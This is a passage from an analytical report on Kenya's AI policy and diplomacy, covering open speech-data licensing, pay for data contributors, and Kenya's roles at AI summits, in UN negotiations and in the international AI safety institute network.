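These are roles more than commitments, because the three sides signed only a letter of intent and the ministry announced no budget, number of languages or datasets. Their one target is 100 "AI diffusion pathways" by 2030, which outsiders could not easily count. The head of EkStep, a private foundation, signed for India, although an Indian minister witnessed the signing. The ministry lists data ownership as a focus but does not say who would own the data. That omission matters most for Kenya, whose contribution presumably includes the users and their speech.

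Mary Kerema signed for Kenya and Kabogo was a witness. The ministry doesn't mention Tanui, so the partnership is evidence of his department's policy but can't substitute for a statement by him.

### Who gains from open data

The Kenyan recordings carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use them, commercially or otherwise, if they give credit. Users must fill in a request form, and the team forbids using the data for surveillance, discrimination or exploitation. Gatere and Microsoft could both build on the data for free, but equal access tends to favour whoever has more of the other resources, and Microsoft has vastly more computing power and more customers to sell to.

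At a panel in June 2025, Melissa Omino, who directs a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, argued that this treats communities "as sources rather than partners". In her view, a speaker who consents to a recording does not give up the community's ownership of its language. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) also reports that Deshni Govender, a South African technology lawyer, said extraction often happens within African countries too, in the name of open collaboration.

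There is also a decent case for sharing data openly. Microsoft has released its model to researchers, and Microsoft Research's *Paza* describes trials of early versions with farmers using Kikuyu and Swahili. That is some return for speakers of these languages, though not one they negotiated. Restrictions can also harm researchers in poorer countries, who, Marivate and colleagues note, often struggle to get closed datasets. Their team weighed the arguments for community control and still chose an open licence. Wanzare's team also chose one, although she called for licences that share benefits while on a panel with Omino.

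Lawyers and researchers have proposed several compromises. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which Omino has promoted, gives African developers open access but sets conditions for others, such as benefit-sharing, according to Amnesty Kenya's *BUILDING TRUST, ACCOUNTABILITY, AND HUMAN RIGHTS IN EAST AFRICA’S DATA ECOSYSTEM*. South Africa's Esethu licence emphasises community ownership and ethical commercial use, but the dataset released under it has only nine hours of speech. Govender pointed to the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty under which users of genetic resources share benefits with the countries that provide them. According to Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, the Masakhane African Languages Hub wants developers to use data only for the purposes speakers agreed to. That is hard to reconcile with a licence that allows almost any use.

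All of these depend on knowing which developers used which data. Microsoft disclosed its use of the Kenyan data, but many developers don't publish their training data, and it is hard to prove from a finished model what it was trained on. Someone would also have to decide who collects the money on behalf of eight million Kikuyu speakers. A benefit-sharing licence probably works best against large companies that care about their reputation, which are also the most able to pay for their own recordings.

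### The people who do the work

The people who made the Kenyan dataset have so far received mostly a one-off payment. Speakers earned 2,000 shillings (about $16) for each hour of speech that passed review. If the project paid that rate throughout, speakers' fees for all 3,005 hours came to about 6 million shillings ($46,000), or roughly $10 per contributor. Wanzare and colleagues say they set every rate above Kenya's minimum wage. When speakers read sentences aloud, an approved hour took 800 to 1,000 sentences and an hour of raw recording yielded about 350, so a reader earned around 700 to 870 shillings per hour of recording.

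Kenyans who label data for foreign AI companies are in a weaker position. They tag images or sort text that the client generally already owns, so a licence based on a community's rights in its language gives them no claim. Their bargaining power comes from contracts and labour law. The specialist training Tanui called for in 2023 would help workers who leave labelling for better jobs but do little to raise the pay of those who stay.

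## What has Kenya done at AI summits and the United Nations, and what was Tanui's part?

Kenya has been active in AI diplomacy for a country of its means, but Tanui has had little visible part in it. Philip Thigo, the Special Envoy on Technology, and Kenya's diplomats in New York have done most of the work. Tanui's trips abroad have mostly been to trade fairs and development conferences, where governments look for partners and money, and seldom to meetings where they negotiate over AI.

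### Tanui in Seoul and Cape Town

The closest thing to an exception is the ministerial conference on AI, digital technologies and democracy in Seoul in March 2024, where Tanui stood in for the cabinet secretary. He spoke at the opening ceremony, and the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, gave the keynote. According to Ranjan, Tanui said Kenya was committed to ethical AI that respects fundamental freedoms and democratic values. Almost any government at a conference on democracy would have said the same, and Ranjan reports no Kenyan proposal or pledge. The conference was separate from the better-known AI Seoul Summit, held two months later.

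In November 2025 Tanui led Kenya's delegation to a summit in Cape Town on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, that governments and companies use to build services. TechAfrica News' *Kenya Deepens Global Partnerships to Drive Digital Transformation* (2025) describes meetings with the World Bank, the German agency GIZ, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the head of Equity Group, a Kenyan bank. The ITU updated the delegation on a project to set up open-source software offices, for which it has chosen Kenya and Trinidad and Tobago as pilot countries. The article doesn't mention AI, but the trip was close to Tanui's main job and dealt with actual projects, while Ranjan reports none from Seoul.

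### Summits where others spoke for Kenya

Musalia Mudavadi, the Prime Cabinet Secretary, represented Kenya at the Global AI Summit in Kigali in April 2025, days after Kenya launched its strategy. As Etyang (2025) reports in *Mudavadi*, he said Kenya aimed to be Africa's leading hub for AI models and urged the continent not to make decisions out of fear. He also thought African governments had made it too expensive to invest in power generation, and that governments couldn't pay for AI without private companies.

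Mudavadi also told the summit that Kenya was among Africa's five most AI-ready countries, citing the 2022 edition of the Oxford Insights index. The assessment from the end of 2024, which Tanui used in his slides a year later, put Kenya eighth. Etyang does not mention Tanui or any agreement Kenya signed in Kigali.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kenya co-chaired one of seven discussion groups, the one on "democratizing" AI resources, according to the High Commission of India in Nairobi's *HC's Speech during AI Summit Pre-event* (2026). The subject suits Kenya, but a co-chair only guides the discussion, and Kenya had no spare processors to offer the group.

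Mary Kerema, the ICT Secretary, spoke for the government in New Delhi. The Tribune's *Kenya seeks deeper collaboration with India in AI, critical minerals* (2026) quotes her inviting India to "get our lithium from Kenya and then build your chips". The offer was a little confused, because manufacturers use lithium mainly in batteries, not chips. She also wanted Kenya to make and export its own products. The main result for Kenya was the letter of intent with India and Italy. The article doesn't mention Tanui.

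Nairobi hosted three large meetings in the first half of 2026. The Africa Forward Summit on 12 May followed the February forum with Italy and the UN Development Programme. At the summit, 30 heads of state signed a declaration with a section on AI. They pledged to mobilise public and private investment in data centres, cloud computing and clean energy, and called for African-led ownership of data and AI systems.

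TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* also reports that the Microsoft and G42 data centre, which Kenya's AI strategy had counted among the country's advantages, is on hold because the parties could not agree on electricity and financing. Kenyan officials acknowledged that the original proposal needed more power than the country could currently dedicate to one site.

A week later Thigo's office was the government partner for AI Everything Kenya x GITEX Kenya, a three-day technology fair. Citizen Digital's *Kenya hosts AI summit as leaders push for digital sovereignty* (2026) quotes him as saying at the opening that "AI is not about ICT alone" and reports that he wanted Africa to present AI as an investment agenda. His point is fair, but it also suits his office, which is outside the ICT ministry.

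Tanui does not appear in press accounts of the three Nairobi meetings. He may well have attended, since reporters rarely list every official present, but there is no sign that he had a prominent role. His AI speaking engagement that May was in South Korea.

### What Kenya did at the United Nations

Kenya's most substantial work has been in New York. When the UN General Assembly wants a negotiated text, its president often appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators. They plan the consultations, listen to governments and other groups, circulate drafts and look for wording everyone can accept. Ekitela Lokaale, Kenya's ambassador to the UN, did this job twice for the WSIS+20 review. Lokaale (2025), in *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes*, described the task as guiding member states through the consultations.

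The post carries some influence, because whoever writes the first draft decides what the others negotiate over. But co-facilitators work for all member states, and other governments would soon object to a draft that favoured Kenya.

Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, an article in The Standard, credits Kenya with co-facilitating the Global Digital Compact alongside Sweden. This is wrong. In a letter of 15 December, the President of the UN General Assembly (2023) named the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia. The UN General Assembly's *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes* lists the same pair, and gives these appointments for the related talks:

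| Negotiation | Co-facilitators | Kenya's role |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Sweden and Zambia | Took part in the negotiations |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | Negotiated for the G77 and China |
| Procedure for WSIS+20, March 2025 | Kenya and Lithuania | Co-facilitator |
| Outcome of WSIS+20, December 2025 | Kenya and Albania | Co-facilitator |

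Orwongo may have confused the compact with WSIS+20. His statement that Kenya helped establish the two UN bodies on AI is fair, although Kenya did so as a negotiator for one side, the G77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries that make up about 69% of the UN's membership. A country that speaks for the bloc can press for what its members want and hold out against wording they dislike, so Kenya was probably in a stronger position than a co-facilitator.

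The account of Kenya's success in those talks comes mostly from Kenyans. *Kenya leads Global South to historic UN Consensus on AI Governance*, Wanja's article for the state broadcaster KBC, cites four Kenyan officials and nobody from another delegation. Lokaale told Wanja that Kenya's "bridge-building helped turn division into consensus", and he credited fellow ambassadors with breaking stalemates. The talks clearly ended in consensus, but Kenya's share of the credit is harder to judge without accounts from other delegations.

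### What the WSIS+20 outcome says about AI

The General Assembly adopted the WSIS+20 outcome on 17 December 2025, by consensus, although Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* records significant reservations from several delegations. Four paragraphs of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* are about AI. In them, member states:

- note the approach to governing AI that they had already adopted in the Global Digital Compact;
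- encourage partnerships to train people and to widen access to open models, training data and computing power;
- ask a working group of UN agencies to map existing training schemes and fill the gaps, including with a fellowship for government officials;
- note the work on the scientific panel and welcome the global dialogue.

These paragraphs impose no obligations on AI companies and don't commit any government to a sum of money. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some governments feared even the fellowship would duplicate existing work.

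The UN agencies reported back in July 2026 with an expanded online catalogue of their AI projects, including a page of fellowships and training. A UNESCO official counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The catalogue makes it easier for officials in Nairobi to find AI courses, but it mainly lists what the agencies already offered.

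WSIS+20 also made the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, permanent. Governments previously had to renew its mandate. The UN chose Nairobi for the 2026 meeting.

Stephen Isaboke, the principal secretary for broadcasting and telecommunications, led Kenya's delegation to the final WSIS+20 meeting in New York. Lokaale and Thigo were with him. Kenya News Agency's *Kenya emerges as leading voice on global digital stage* quotes him telling delegates that AI "must serve development, inclusion, and sustainability, not deepen inequality". Isaboke and William Kabogo, the cabinet secretary, had led the delegation to an earlier WSIS+20 event in Geneva, according to *Kenyan Delegation Participates in WSIS+20 High-Level Event in Geneva*, from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. Neither account mentions Tanui, probably because of how the ministry divides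 its work, since the UN's telecoms agency is a natural counterpart for Isaboke's department.

### The Environment Assembly resolution

Kenya took more initiative at the UN Environment Assembly, which meets in Nairobi. In October 2025, Thigo presented a draft resolution on the environmental impact of AI, as Naliaka (2025) reports in *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly*. Armenia and the EU co-sponsored it, according to the Council of the EU, and the assembly adopted a version that December. According to the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment*, no multilateral body had passed a resolution on the subject before. Kenya is a founding member of that coalition.

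Kenya lost some of its text in the negotiations. Orwongo reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates resisted provisions on the environmental effects of AI over its whole life cycle, and forced the removal of references to water and energy consumption. The loss was considerable, because water and energy use are two of the most obvious ways a data centre affects the place that hosts it.

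Deborah Barasa, the environment minister, was blunter than the resolution. In Nation's *Kenya scores big at UNEA-7*, she said data centres could not come to Africa on "the old extractive model", in which the Global South supplies cheap land and water and the value goes elsewhere. Two months later, Kerema offered lithium to Indian chipmakers, which is hard to reconcile with her position.

Water and energy came up again in June 2026, when António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on every major AI company to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems. Companies are free to ignore him. Kenya may have helped put the issue on the UN's agenda, though Guterres didn't credit Kenya when he described the initiative in Geneva.

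### The Global Dialogue in July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. There is no readily available account of whether Kenya spoke in the plenary or what it said.

The best evidence of Kenya's position that week is a speech Kabogo gave at a separate event in Geneva on 7 July. Kenya was joining Spain, France and the EU in a coalition to protect children from AI risks. He argued that many AI systems handle African languages poorly, so safety measures designed for English may not work for a child who uses another language. "Every child's life is of equal worth in every language," he said, as quoted in Dawan Africa's *Kenya joins global coalition to protect children from AI risks* (2026).

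Kabogo was unusually specific for a Kenyan official speaking abroad about AI. He identified a way existing products could fail African users, and he committed Kenya to serving as a regional hub for finding and taking down AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, developing safety tools for schools, and sharing the findings of a survey covering all 47 of its counties. Dawan Africa gives no budget or starting date for the hub.

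### The network of AI safety institutes

Kenya is a founding member of a network of governments that collaborate on testing advanced AI. The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Thigo represented Kenya, the only African member, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. At the first meeting, the members discussed the risks of synthetic content, how to test foundation models (large general-purpose systems that developers use to build products), and how to assess the dangers of advanced systems.

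The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became its coordinator around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. The new name no longer includes "safety" or "institutes", so it fits Kenya better, because the country doesn't appear to have a working safety institute. The government promised a national AI risk and safety institute in its 2025 strategy, but there is no public sign that it has opened.

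The Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT) has an AI centre, which joined a UN-supported training network in July 2026. JKUAT describes the centre's purpose as building AI capacity in Africa, which is different from testing advanced models for dangerous behaviour.

An April 2025 commentary from Brookings, the American think tank, credits Kenya with "shaping global standards" through its membership of the network. That seems too strong, because membership gives Kenya access to expertise more than it demonstrates expertise at home. Countries with large testing teams can bring results to the network, and those results persuade other specialists. Kenya can still be useful without such a team, for instance by helping to test models in Swahili, and its officials get an early look at methods that few other African governments see.

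### How much influence does this give Kenya?

Orwongo argues that Kenya is right to concentrate on multilateral forums, because smaller countries have more influence there than when they deal directly with major powers. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and 134 developing countries that negotiate together are hard to ignore. Kenya has far less to withhold if it bargains alone with Washington or Microsoft. A small country can also raise a subject that larger ones would have left alone, as Kenya did at the Environment Assembly. Aneja and Gupta (2026) add in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that other opportunities for cooperation are shrinking quickly, which makes the remaining ones more valuable.

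The objection is that the important decisions about AI happen elsewhere. A few companies decide which systems to build and release, and only a few governments can stop them. Guterres conceded most of this when he opened the Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he said a handful of companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, and that most nations had had no say. He put private investment in AI infrastructure at nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

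The Dialogue can do little about that directly because, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out, it is not a regulator. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) says that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone", which is an optimistic description of how things work now. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, told delegates that effective participation takes skills, infrastructure and finance as well as a place in the discussions.

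Deciding by consensus also protects every country, including those that want weaker rules. It gave Kenya and the G77 a strong bargaining position over the AI panel, but four months later three energy exporters used it to remove the references to water and energy from the environment resolution.

The objection seems right about the development of the most advanced systems. It is hard to name a model that any company changed or held back because of a text Kenya helped to negotiate. Kenya more plausibly influences what the UN itself does, such as which risks its scientists study, whom it trains and where it sends help. Guterres told the Dialogue that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. The G77 has enough votes to approve such a fund, but most of the money would have to come from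 richer governments and companies, which can decline to pay.
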